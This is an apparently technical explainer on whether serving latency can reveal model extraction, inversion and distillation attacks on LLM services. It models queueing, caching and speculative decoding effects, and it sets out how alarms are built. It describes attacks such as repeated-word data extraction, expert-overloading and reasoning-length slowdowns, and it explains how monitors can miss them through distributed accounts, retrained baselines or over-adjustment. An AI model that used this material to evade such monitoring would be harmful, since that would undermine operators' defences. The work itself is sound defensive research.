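With continuous batching, a new request usually makes each step a little longer for everyone instead of waiting its turn. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, start from this. They split the latency L into a part C₁ that doesn't depend on load and a part C₂ for each of the B requests in progress:

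L = C₁ + B × C₂

Operators don't set B directly, but Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, says that the number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate R multiplied by the time each one stays. Replacing B with R × L and solving for L gives

L = C₁ / (1 − R × C₂)

This reduces to the M/M/1 formula if C₁ and C₂ both equal 1/μ. On a batched service, C₂ is much smaller than C₁, so the curve has the same shape but latency starts to climb at a much higher request rate.

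Kong and colleagues tested the formula on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They tried 16 combinations of prompt and answer length on several models, raising the request rate in steps. The measured latencies were close to the predicted curve. They left out the highest loads, where the program starts interrupting requests and latency becomes unstable. The formula is therefore least reliable at the loads where an attack would have the largest effect.

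The two-day attack has a quite different effect on such a service. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* gives measured processing times for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on one H100 graphics processor. Each step takes 6.68 milliseconds regardless of the batch, plus 0.0201 milliseconds for every token it processes and a tiny amount for every stored token it reads. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer adds about 65 milliseconds of work on top of the fixed step time. At 1.2 requests a second, each request takes about 3.63 seconds from start to finish, nearly all of it the fixed time for 501 steps. The attacker's extra 0.58 requests a second raise that to 3.78 seconds, a 4% increase.

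The same attack made the one-at-a-time service 3.6 times slower. Much of the difference comes from capacity, since the H100 could handle about 13 of these requests a second and is nearly idle at 1.2. If it were already handling 9.3 a second, the attack would add about 10% to the response time. The queueing model's predictions of inter-token latency were off by about 5% on average, so an operator who used the model to estimate the normal response time could easily miss a 4% rise.

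The attack increases the number of requests by 48%, so an operator would see it much more easily in the request count than in the response times.

The load an attack adds depends on how much work each request takes, which varies widely between attacks. In the repeated-word attack, a 64-token prompt could produce a 4,000-token answer. Each such request would take about eight times as much work as the ordinary one on the same hardware. If an attacker sent 25,000 of them in a day, the gap between tokens would grow by about 20% for all customers. Requests would rise by 24%, but output tokens would nearly triple, so the output token count is by far the best of the three signals.

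Recovering a model's last layer is the opposite case, because its 840,000 or so requests are very small. With 64-token prompts, they would take about 18 minutes of the H100's time in total. Spread over a day, they would slow other customers by around 1.4% but increase the number of requests about ninefold. The time and slowdown estimates are extrapolations, because the measurements behind them didn't include answers that short.

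When load does slow a batched service, the gaps between tokens usually grow before any queue forms. *An Approximate Queueing Model* compared two ways of deciding how many copies of a model to run. In a test with short prompts and long answers, one method ran fewer copies and so had larger batches. Its worst average gap between tokens was 17.2 milliseconds, compared with 9.5 for the other method. No request had to queue under either method, so an operator who watched only the queue would have missed the slowdown.

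Many services also add hardware automatically as demand grows, which can hide an attack from latency monitoring. In the same experiments, the request rate rose fourfold in steps and then fell again. The better controller, which ran up to three copies, exceeded its latency targets in only 7 of 127 measurement periods. An attack that added 50% more traffic would be well within its range. The operator would pay for the extra hardware, and might notice the attack in the bill before noticing it in the response times.

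### The cost of the attacker's own requests

The effects described so far come from load. Residual latency already allows for load, so these effects would not appear in it, however large they were. Residual latency can reveal an attack only if the attack's requests take an unusual amount of time for their length.

Long answers don't meet that condition, because they raise total latency but barely change inter-token latency. On the H100 above, a 4,000-token answer takes about 29 seconds when the service is quiet, compared with 3.6 seconds for a 500-token answer. Each step has to read more stored text as the answer grows, but by the end this adds only about 0.2 milliseconds, or 3%, to the time between tokens. The number of tokens therefore explains almost all of the difference in total latency.

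#### The prefix cache

The prefix cache can make two prompts of equal length take different times. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the commercial services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using research agents with 10,000-token instructions and 40 sessions for each setting. To force cache misses, the researchers put a random identifier at the start of the prompt. The best caching strategy for each model shortened time to first token by 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for GPT-4o. At 50,000 tokens, caching cut GPT-4o's time from 4.3 to 1.7 seconds.

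An attack that starts every prompt with different text would therefore get its first tokens more slowly than a customer whose prompts share a long opening. Commercial services cache only prompts above a minimum length, which was between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens for the models that Lumer and colleagues tested, so a templated attack would get faster first tokens only if its template is long enough. A question with a short passage, as in Model Leeching, would usually be too short to benefit.

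A template longer than the minimum may still miss the cache. In *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression*, a 2026 study of caching costs, a shared opening of about 2,000 tokens hit the cache in 53% of the first five calls after the initial one, and in 83% of the first 30. Openings of about 4,000 tokens or more hit every time. On a service like that, an attacker's templated requests would get faster over the first few dozen, but so would those of any new customer who used a template.

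The experiments by Lumer and colleagues also show how noisy these timings are. For 500-token prompts, where caching could not have had an effect, three of the models were 10–18% slower with caching switched on. The researchers put this down to variation in the servers. The slowdown is about as large as the speedup GPT-5.2 got from caching a prompt twenty times as long.

Every cache miss also leaves less capacity for other customers, because the service has to repeat the prefill. A stream of varied attack prompts could push those customers' entries out of the cache too. Nobody seems to have measured how much an extraction attack would do this, but when Yan and Zhang stopped customers from sharing cached openings, ordinary users' median time to first token rose by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. An attack would have to displace most of the shared entries to have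 the same effect.

In book extraction, the growing prompt always starts with text the attacker has already sent. If the service caches that text, the first token should arrive almost as quickly late in the book as early on. Without caching, the wait should grow with every request, but prompt length would also predict this growth.

#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding could make some attacks faster than ordinary use. Kong and colleagues assume that the main model accepts each guessed token with the same probability, α. If the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens produced in each step is

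E = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With four guesses, a service produces 1.9 tokens per step when α is 0.5 and 4.1 when α is 0.9. The easier text would therefore arrive about twice as fast if the steps take equally long.

The repeated-word attack should produce text that is very easy to predict. Some services guess upcoming tokens without a draft model. They look for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens in the prompt or answer and copy what followed, a method called n-gram speculation. In *APEX*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with up to 16 guesses at a time. Answers came 4.2 times as fast as without speculation on average, and 6.4 times as fast when the model was completing long code files, which are repetitive. An answer that repeats one word hundreds of times would suit the method even better. The gaps between tokens would be very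 short at first, then lengthen abruptly when the model switched to other text. This timing pattern would be distinctive, but the operator could also just look for answers that contain the same word several hundred times.

The effect of memorised text is harder to predict. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found that the main model tended to be more certain at the tokens it accepted than at those it rejected. A model reproducing a memorised book should be very certain of each word, which suggests it would accept more guesses. But the guesses often come from a much smaller model, which may never have memorised the book, and the main model would then reject many of them. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, found only a weak link between uncertainty and rejection, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.15. Of the four kinds of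 task, ordinary chat had the highest uncertainty but also the highest acceptance rate.

Distillation raises the same problem. Many of the disclosed campaigns asked for code or worked reasoning. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that its multi-token method sped up code and mathematics more than other tasks, with speedups of about 1.5 to 5.2 times. Abdellatif's result for chat suggests the opposite ranking. The two studies used different methods, so an operator would have to measure the effect on their own service before deciding whether fast or slow answers were suspicious.

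Speculative decoding may not speed up unusual text. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) found only a very small speed-up for languages with little training data, because the main model rarely accepted the guesses. Prompts that lead to strange or random text might be slow for the same reason. An alarm triggered by slow tokens would then also flag customers who write in those languages.

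Kong and colleagues found that speculation usually helps less as a service gets busier, and can make it slower, because drafting and checking take up capacity that other requests need. An operator would therefore have to compare tokens produced at similar load and with the same speculation settings before drawing conclusions from any difference between them.

#### Models that vary their own work

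Some language models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Services often spread these experts over several processors. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called RepetitionCurse, which fills the prompt with repeated tokens so that they all go to the same few experts. This overloads some processors while others are idle, and it raised latency on Mixtral-8x7B 3.06-fold.

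The repeated-word extraction attack might cause a similar slowdown, which would reduce any gain from speculative decoding. But the slowdown would probably be much smaller, because the repetition is in the answer, which the model writes a few tokens at a time, and not in a long prompt that it processes all at once.

A fixed-size image classifier should take as long to process an inversion query as any other query. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which deliberate attempts to make image classifiers work harder raised their energy use by at most 3%, and inversion queries aren't designed to do this.

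Early-exit networks stop computing as soon as they are confident enough. An attack called DeepSloth, which makes them less confident, forced nearly all inputs through the later layers. In a set-up that ran those layers in the cloud, average latency rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one dataset and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. An inversion attack might accidentally cause a smaller slowdown. Its early images don't resemble anyone in particular and could go through all the layers, but as the search raised the confidence score, the images would start to exit early and response times would fall. An operator of an early-exit network could test this prediction, but it doesn't apply to the more common fixed-size networks.

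### Expected changes for each attack

The table lists these effects. Their sizes are calculated for the examples above, except for the caching figures, which Lumer and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts.

| Attack | Attacker's own requests | Other customers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion of a fixed-size classifier | no change in processing time | about +11% at ten queries a second; up to a minute's wait behind an unrestricted burst |
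| Inversion of an early-exit classifier | perhaps slower at first, then faster; size unknown | as above, or somewhat more |
| Repeated-word extraction | total about eight times as long; gaps between tokens probably shorter with n-gram speculation | about +20% on one H100 for 25,000 requests in a day |
| Book extraction | first token slower as the prompt grows, but much less so with caching (1.7 against 4.3 seconds at 50,000 tokens) | too small to notice from one conversation |
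| Training a substitute with 100,000 templated prompts | first token 6–31% faster with a 10,000-token template; no change with a short one | over two days, +4% on one H100 or 3.6 times as long on the small one-at-a-time service; over 60 days, +2.5% or less |
| Recovering the last layer | very short total, because the output is one token | about +1.4% on one H100 over a day |
| Disclosed distillation campaigns | longer total if the prompts ask for reasoning; effect on gaps unknown | at most about +2.4% at the example provider |

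### When latency adds to request and token counts

In most rows, the request or token count would change more than the response times. Counts are also tied to accounts, so if one customer's output tokens triple, the log shows which customer it was. A slowdown affects everyone in the batch, and the attacker may notice it least. The survey of extraction defences by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this. It divides monitoring into methods that analyse query patterns, look for unusual behaviour, or estimate how much information the answers have given away, and it does not list response time as a separate category.

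Latency can be more useful to an operator when request or token counts are incomplete. An intruder in the company's network might query the model directly, bypassing the gateway that logs requests. Recorded traffic would stay flat while the hardware got busier, and unexplained slowness could be the first sign. Slowness could also reveal unrecorded work if a counter leaves out hidden reasoning tokens, or if another team runs unlogged jobs on the same processors, though those jobs would be harmless.

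It can also help when requests take more work without getting longer, as with overloaded experts or images that no longer exit early. Cache misses are another example in principle, but commercial services report how many input tokens came from the cache, so an operator can read that number directly instead of inferring it from a noisy delay.

An auditor or customer who sees only their own requests doesn't know how many requests other users send, so timing may be their only evidence. They could tell that the service had slowed down, but not whether an attacker, a popular new product or a failed machine had caused it.

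## Measuring latency and allowing for ordinary load

To judge whether a response was slow, an operator must know how long it should have taken. This requires a detailed log, a steady supply of test requests and a model of normal latency fitted to the log. Residual latency is the difference between the measured latency and the model's prediction, and much of it has ordinary causes too.

### What to log

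The fields that CoSAI recommends for each request include the time, the identity of the user or machine, the model's name and version, token usage and a session number, but only one latency figure. To tell a long queue from a long answer, the operator has to split that figure up and add some context:

- the account, the model version and the machine that handled the request
- the times when the request arrived, left the queue, and produced its first and last tokens
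- the median and longest gaps between tokens
- the number of input tokens, how many of them came from the cache, and the number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning
- how many other requests the machine was handling
- whether the request failed or stopped early

The longest gap between tokens is worth recording because a short stall barely changes the average. A two-second pause in a 300-token answer raises the average gap by less than 7 milliseconds.

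Common serving software already measures most of these times. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists queueing time, prefill time, time per output token, and the number of prompt tokens that the server computed instead of taking from the cache. Red Hat's *AI Inference metrics* adds the number of cache lookups, cache hits, and times the server interrupted a request to make room for others. But vLLM publishes the times as histograms, which count how many requests fell into each range. These can show that the service slowed down but not whose requests were slow, so the operator also needs a record of every request.

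Such a record is practical even for a large service and doesn't have to contain the prompts. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, published a log of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a model-hosting platform, covering April 2025 to April 2026. Each entry has an anonymised user, the machine, the start and end times, the time to first token and the token counts. The platform recorded cached tokens only in the last two months, so the log doesn't show whether a slow first token in the earlier months followed a cache miss.

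The server should measure latency, because a customer's own measurement includes network delay, and a customer who receives the whole answer at once can't see when the first token appeared. *Latency Predictor*, which documents part of llm-d, an open-source system for serving models across many machines, similarly warns that the mode for timing first tokens gives wrong values for answers that aren't streamed. Client timings from a few test computers are still worth collecting. If they rise while the server's timings don't, the delay is probably in the network.

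Failed requests belong in the log too. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.31 million requests to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud over 213 days. On average, more than 5% of the requests from ChatGPT conversations failed. An operator who leaves failures out of the log may record the lowest average latency during the service's worst periods.

### Sending canary requests

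A canary request is a test request that the operator sends at fixed intervals to see whether the whole service has slowed. For example, the operator might send a 1,000-token prompt once a minute and ask for exactly 100 tokens of output. Because the request never changes, a lasting change in its response time must come from the service or the other traffic on it.

The prefix cache would speed up every canary after the first. The operator can prevent this by starting each prompt with a random identifier, as Lumer and colleagues did in their caching experiments. Alternating between canaries with and without the identifier tests both prefill and the cache.

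Canaries should also go directly to each machine. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the router shortlists the few least busy machines, then chooses the one most likely to have the prompt cached. Canaries sent through such a router would mostly measure the machines in the best condition. One extra canary through the public address is enough to check the router and the network.

Latency varies from one canary to the next, so an operator should compare medians over an hour or so. Canaries can also miss a problem that affects only certain content. If an attacker overloads a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model, a canary whose tokens mostly go to other experts may slow down much less than some customers' requests.

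### Fitting the expected latency

The simplest estimate of time to first token divides the number of uncached input tokens by the speed of prefill. *Context Is Not Free* (2026) uses this estimate to choose between data centres, and notes that the estimate leaves out the network, queueing, scheduling and the cache lookup. The estimate also treats prefill speed as constant, although it varies with prompt length and load.

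*Accuracy Is Speed* (2026) adds a term for load:

expected latency = c × (T + 0.7 × R)

Here c is the model's measured time per token, T is the estimated number of tokens in the request, and R is the number of tokens the model is already processing or has queued. The paper's experiments used a weight of 0.7, and another service would need its own. The formula is meant for routing requests, where a rough estimate is good enough. An operator looking for unexplained delays of a few per cent needs to predict the delay before the first token and the gaps between later tokens separately, because they depend on different things.

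*Predicted-Latency Based Scheduling for LLMs*, by Mitra, Braun and colleagues at Google, describes a system that does this. They trained a model on completed requests to predict both times from the prompt length, the share of the prompt in the cache, the queue, the number of running requests and memory use. Its predictions were off by about 5% on average. llm-d publishes the predicted and actual times side by side, so an operator has most of what they need to calculate residuals. But these are histograms for each model, so comparing accounts would mean saving the prediction for every request. llm-d also assumes that all the machines have the same processors and settings. An operator with mixed hardware should fit each type separately, and each model version too.

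*LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran on thousands of processors at Alibaba Cloud for over six months. It predicts how long each decode step should take from the number of requests in the batch and the amount of stored text the processor has to read, then raises alerts based on the difference between predicted and actual times. The team left out queueing, which depends on the state of the whole system. They concentrated on decode because prefill times varied widely even for prompts of the same length, mainly due to cache hits.

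Given the same inputs, a polynomial formula's predictions were off by 35% on average, and those from a set of decision trees by 6%. The server overlaps the processor's calculations with other work, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. This puts a kink in the curve that the polynomial could not fit. Adding inputs from the server's internal scheduling reduced the error to 1.5%, but the team rejected that version because it fit the quirks of one program instead of the limits of the hardware.

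To test the alerts, Du, Ren and colleagues deliberately caused faults that slowed processors or saturated the links between them. The system caught nearly all of these faults, with a false positive rate of 0.59%. This is good evidence that residuals can reveal hardware faults, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal extraction or inversion. The tests included no such attacks, and a decode step serves many accounts at once.

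Time of day should be added to the model last, to account for regular effects that the other inputs miss, such as a nightly backup that slows the network. Including it can also hide an attack, because if somebody runs an extraction job at two every morning, the latency the model predicts for that hour will gradually rise.

Latency models need retraining because traffic changes, but retraining creates the same risk. *AGFT* (2025) compared Azure traffic from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that models built on historical data quickly become "stale". To keep up with such changes, Mitra and colleagues retrain continuously on recent requests, and keep some examples from each level of memory use and cache reuse so that the model still fits conditions that have become rare. But when a distillation campaign lasts for weeks, its traffic enters the training data, and any slowdown it causes becomes part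 of the expected latency. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping an older model, fitted to a period that somebody has reviewed, and investigating when its predictions increasingly differ from the current model's.

### A worked example

Suppose that, on a given machine at a given load, the fitted model is:

expected latency = 0.1 ms × uncached input tokens + 20 ms × output tokens

No request in this example has to queue. The residual is the observed latency minus the expected latency:

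| Request | Uncached input tokens | Output tokens | Expected | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1,000 | 300 | 6.1 s | 6.1 s | 0 |
| Same question, long answer | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80.1 s | 80.1 s | 0 |
| Long document, not in the cache | 50,000 | 300 | 11.0 s | 11.0 s | 0 |
| Second account, at 25 ms per output token | 1,000 | 300 | 6.1 s | 7.6 s | 1.5 s |

The 80-second response is by far the slowest only because it is long. An alarm set at, say, 30 seconds would flag it but miss the second account, whose answers arrive in under 8 seconds. If the canaries had also slowed to 25 milliseconds per token, the cause would probably be load or hardware. Their speed did not change, so the 1.5 seconds needs another explanation.

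With typical errors of 5–6%, a 6.1-second prediction would often be wrong by 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. A residual of 1.5 seconds is about four times as large, but could still occur by chance in a single request. Averaging over many requests reduces random errors but not errors that the requests share, so ten thousand requests to one slightly slow machine can produce a convincing residual for an innocent account.

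Even a real residual can have several causes. Without speculative decoding, all the requests in a batch advance at the same pace, so the second account can't be slower than a canary in the same batch. Its requests may have gone to a different machine or arrived at busier times than the canaries, and the log can confirm or rule out both. If the machine and timing match, the main model is most likely rejecting more of the guessed tokens, which can happen with harmless requests as well as attacks.

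### How much ordinary traffic varies

Several companies have published studies of their production traffic. None of them labelled attacks, so some of the traffic described below as ordinary may have been hostile.

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to twelve models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. Within a day, average prompt length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 and average answer length by up to 1.46, and the two didn't always move together. On one model, prompts grew by 13% between midnight and the afternoon while answers shrank by 18%. An operator who compared total latency at those two times might see little difference, even if the service had become noticeably slower per token.

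Not every service has daily peaks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, found no marked daily cycle in the 1.48 billion requests that a global marketplace for models received over four months. They attribute this to customers being spread around the world. But traffic was uneven from second to second. The busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% of an hour's requests for the steadiest group of models, and up to 18% at some hours for others.

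Normal traffic also depends on how customers use a service. In Azure data collected by Wang and colleagues, people's chats with a model followed working hours and dropped off at weekends, while requests from programs came in irregular bursts. A burst from a program at three in the morning is therefore not unusual. Requests from an individual account can also come fast enough to look automated. Nixon and colleagues found that when a user sent consecutive requests to the same model, about half came within a tenth of a second of the one before.

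Bursts of ordinary traffic can slow a service in the same ways an attack would. *DualScale* (2026) found that traffic in a seven-day Azure log was uneven at every scale from seconds to hours. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) replayed 15 minutes of Azure coding requests on a 70-billion-parameter model. Three bursts raised both the time to first token and the time for each later token. Requests at the start of a burst took especially long to finish, because the machine was processing the prompts of later requests while generating answers to the earlier ones.

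The studies differ on which measurement rises under overload. In the year-long log that Nixon and colleagues studied, time to first token rose sharply on overloaded machines, especially for long prompts, while decode time depended mostly on the length of the answer. In the experiments with *An Approximate Queueing Model* described earlier, the gaps between tokens grew before any queue formed. Prompt and answer lengths probably explain much of the difference, since the requests in the log mostly had long prompts and short answers. An operator who doesn't know which pattern to expect should watch both measurements.

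Cache use is just as uneven. At an internal Google service, Mitra and colleagues found that the cache supplied up to about 94% of prompt tokens, but that this share often fell sharply when traffic changed. Nixon and colleagues report that most requests reuse either almost all of their prompt or almost none of it. At the speed in the worked example, a 20,000-token prompt would take almost no time to process in the first case and about two seconds in the second. An average of one second would be far off for most requests, so a model of expected latency needs each request's cached token count.

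For prompts with images, the token count isn't enough to predict the time to first token. Xiang and colleagues found that half of the requests to one model that accepts images spent 75% of that time on downloading, resizing and encoding the images before prefill began. Without separate timings for those steps, a customer whose large photographs are hosted on a slow website would seem to have a large residual.

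### Telling ordinary causes apart

With these measurements in place, most ordinary slowdowns can be told apart. The patterns below are typical, and several can occur at once.

| Cause | Server timings | Canaries | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily peak | queue times, gaps or both rise over hours | slower on most machines | the same hours on earlier days |
| Product launch | sudden rise across many accounts | slower on most machines | release dates, new accounts |
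| New deployment | abrupt, lasting change in either direction | change at the same moment | model and software versions |
| Cold start | very slow first tokens, then recovery | slow on the new machine only | when the machine started |
| Long prompt in the batch | one long gap for every request in the batch | one slow result now and then | a large uncached prompt at that moment |
| Cache eviction | slower first tokens, gaps much less affected | slower only without the random identifier, if at all | cached token counts |
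| Hardware fault | every step slower on one machine | slower on that machine | similar machines at similar load |
| Network fault | no change | slower only through the public address | customers on the same route |

A product launch needs particular care because attackers may switch to the new model immediately, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. A surge of genuine customers at the same time would make the attackers' traffic harder to notice and be a convincing explanation for any slowdown.

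Cold starts happen when a service adds a machine to meet demand. The machine has to load the model before it can answer, and its prefix cache starts empty, so its first customers wait longer than usual. If the operator routes all of a new customer's requests to a new machine, the customer's residual will be high for reasons unrelated to what they sent.

Comparing processors with each other is often a more reliable way to detect hardware faults than comparing one processor with its own past. Large models run on several processors that do nearly identical work in parallel, so one that falls behind the others stands out whatever the load. *Kunlun Anomaly Troubleshooter* (2025) compares each processor both with the others and with its own earlier repetitions of the same operation.

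### Attacks that aim to slow the service

Some attackers try to make a service slow, expensive to run or unusable, rather than copy its model or take its data. A traditional denial-of-service attack does this with a flood of requests. The attacks that Gu and colleagues survey instead make each request require unusually heavy computation, so a few requests of normal size can disrupt the service without exceeding a limit on request rates.

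One method makes a reasoning model generate a very long chain of reasoning. Gu and colleagues cite a report of a single harmless-looking prompt that produced tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At 20 milliseconds each, 20,000 tokens would take 400 seconds. Output length explains this whole delay if the log counts hidden reasoning as output, but the 400 seconds are left unexplained if it counts only the visible answer.

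Image services can also be vulnerable if the amount of work depends on the picture. An object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds, usually ends by comparing overlapping boxes and removing duplicates. The work can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that produces ten times as many false boxes may need a hundred times as many comparisons. A customer's picture of a crowded street also increases the number of comparisons, but by less.

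Whether such an attack harms the service depends on more than how much work it adds. If a step normally takes 1% of the response time, making it ten times slower adds only 9% to the total. Gu and colleagues note that spare capacity and time limits can absorb an increase. They add that queues can make delays build up, and shared hardware can spread them to other users.

These attacks make residuals harder to interpret. Somebody copying a model wants many useful answers and has no reason to slow them down, so a very large residual is more likely to come from a fault or a deliberate slowdown than from extraction. Operators can usually tell extraction apart from these other causes by checking the request log, since extraction tends to need many requests of fairly normal size. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT was an exception, because its short prompts and very long answers would look much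 like an attempt to waste the operator's computing time. The operator would have to check the text of the answers to find that some of it came from the training data.

### Attributing load to accounts

Adjusting for load creates a statistical trap, because the attacker's requests are part of the load. Suppose the gap between tokens on one machine is 15 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds for every request in progress, and every answer has 250 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore prefill. The machine then behaves as follows:

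| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests per second | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's requests per second | 0 | 6 |
| Requests in progress | 50 | 100 |
| Gap between tokens | 20 ms | 25 ms |
| Time per answer | 5 s | 6.25 s |
| Gap predicted from requests in progress | 20 ms | 25 ms |
| Residual | 0 | 0 |

Every customer now waits 25% longer because of the attack. But the statistical model includes the 100 requests in progress as an input, so it correctly predicts a gap of 25 milliseconds and leaves no residual. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. The analysis controls for something that the suspected cause changes, and so removes the effect it was meant to find. Leaving load out of the model would be no better, because every afternoon peak would then look like an attack.

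The operator can fix this by keeping load in the model but attributing it to accounts. For each account, the operator estimates how fast the service would have been without that account's requests. In the example, the attacker has an average of 37.5 of the 100 requests in progress. Without them, 62.5 remain, and the estimated gap is 21.25 milliseconds. The attacker's requests therefore account for 3.75 of the 5 extra milliseconds.

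This estimate is still too low. The attack slows the answers to ordinary customers, so their requests stay on the machine longer and 62.5 are in progress instead of 50. To include this effect, the operator has to remove the attacker's arrivals and recalculate the number of requests in progress with the queueing formula for batched services. The result is 50 requests, a gap of 20 milliseconds and the full 5 milliseconds of delay.

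The same problem affects the other inputs. Adjusting for output tokens removes nearly all of the extra latency from a repeated-word attack. Adjusting for uncached tokens hides the delay to other customers when an attacker's varied prompts push those customers' text out of the cache. The operator should therefore also attribute output tokens and cache misses to accounts. A residual of zero means only that the measured inputs explain the delay.

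Attribution works better when a few clients send most of the requests. On one of the models that Xiang and colleagues studied, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and changes in their request rates explained most of the shifts in total traffic. An operator could check 29 accounts by hand. On a service for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, however, the ten largest of 25,913 clients sent only half of the requests.

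The account that causes the most delay will usually be a large, legitimate customer, so the operator should compare each account with its own history. Xiang and colleagues found that the request rates of the largest clients varied widely, while the lengths of their prompts and answers often stayed stable. A large customer that suddenly doubles its requests is therefore less unusual than one whose prompts abruptly change in length, though a new product could cause either change.

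Attributing the gap to single accounts fails when the attacker uses a large number of them. If 3,000 accounts shared the six requests a second in the example, each would send one request every 500 seconds and add less than 0.002 milliseconds to the gap. The operator would have to group related accounts, for instance by payment method or prompt template, before calculating their combined effect. Nixon and colleagues noticed that many users of a popular model became active at the same times, and suggest that these may have been related accounts sharing traffic to stay under the platform's limits. They saw the pattern in a plot of which users sent requests and when, without using latency data.

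## Setting an alarm and testing how well it detects attacks

After calculating residual latency, an operator must still decide how large a residual should trigger an alarm. Request counts, token counts and measures of prompt content also need thresholds. Because attackers are rare, even a detector that seldom makes mistakes can produce many more false alarms than real ones.

### Fixed thresholds and cumulative sums

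The simplest alarm compares each traffic window with a fixed threshold. Suppose each window is one hour and the operator averages the residuals in it. Past weeks show the usual average and its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Each new hour then gets a score:

z = (this hour's average − usual average) / standard deviation

A common rule is to raise an alarm when z is above 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one in 741 harmless hours will trigger a false alarm, or roughly one a month.

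A fixed threshold is slow to catch small, lasting changes. If the standard deviation is 2% of the expected latency, an hour's latency has to be 6% above the expected level to trigger the alarm. A lasting slowdown of 2%, close to what Alibaba's busiest day would have caused at the example provider, is one standard deviation. Each hour would then have a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, and the alarm would take about 44 hours on average to go off.

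A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small shifts until they become noticeable:

S(now) = max(0, S(previous) + z − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, h. The allowance k is subtracted every time, so ordinary ups and downs pull the sum back towards zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per window on average and reaches the limit after about ten windows. For example:

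| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

None of these scores is above 2, so the fixed threshold would have missed them all. On harmless traffic, the same settings give a false alarm about once in 930 windows, or every 39 days with hourly windows. The fixed threshold detects a large, sudden change faster, so it makes sense to run both.

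These figures assume that each hour's score is independent of the one before, but a busy afternoon or a slow machine affects several hours in a row. If the latency model underestimates latency by 1.5 standard deviations for five hours every afternoon, S rises by 1 in each of those hours and the alarm goes off every day. Even if the correlation is only 0.5 between neighbouring hours and halves with each further hour, the sum of many scores has about three times the variance it would have if the hours were independent, so S reaches the limit far more often.

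The operator can correct for this by running the detector on past weeks and raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough, though this slows detection. The hours in each week have to stay in order, because shuffling them would remove the correlation. The weeks also have to be recent. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested detectors of query content on a public log of real chatbot conversations. Thresholds set once, on early weeks, were meant to trigger alarms in 1% of later harmless weeks but triggered them in 12%.

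### Few attackers among many accounts

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, of which 10 belong to attackers. A detector catches 90% of the attackers and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so its precision is 9/109, or about 8%.

Catching all ten attackers would raise the precision only to 9%. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more:

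| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Testing accounts repeatedly produces more false alarms. If the detector tests every account daily with a 1% false-positive rate, and each day's result is independent, it will flag 26% of harmless accounts at least once in 30 days. A separate hourly CUSUM for each of the 10,000 accounts, with the settings above, would raise about 260 false alarms a day.

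When a campaign is larger, a greater share of alarms are real, but most can still be false. If all 3,500 accounts from Alibaba's busiest day were on a service with a million accounts, the first detector would flag 3,150 of them and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

### Published evidence on timing

A search found no published tests of using latency to detect inversion or extraction. CoSAI suggests that abrupt changes in latency may indicate misuse, but the detection rate and false positive rate of this signal are unknown.

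The closest study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), uses the start and end times of requests to work out which accounts share a controller. The method doesn't depend on whether responses are unusually slow.

Suppose a program runs eight workers that share forty accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer and then picks another account at random. At most eight requests are in progress at once, and when one account goes idle, another soon becomes busy. Khilar measured this pattern by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated accounts, but about 0.2 for these forty if each worker is busy 80% of the time.

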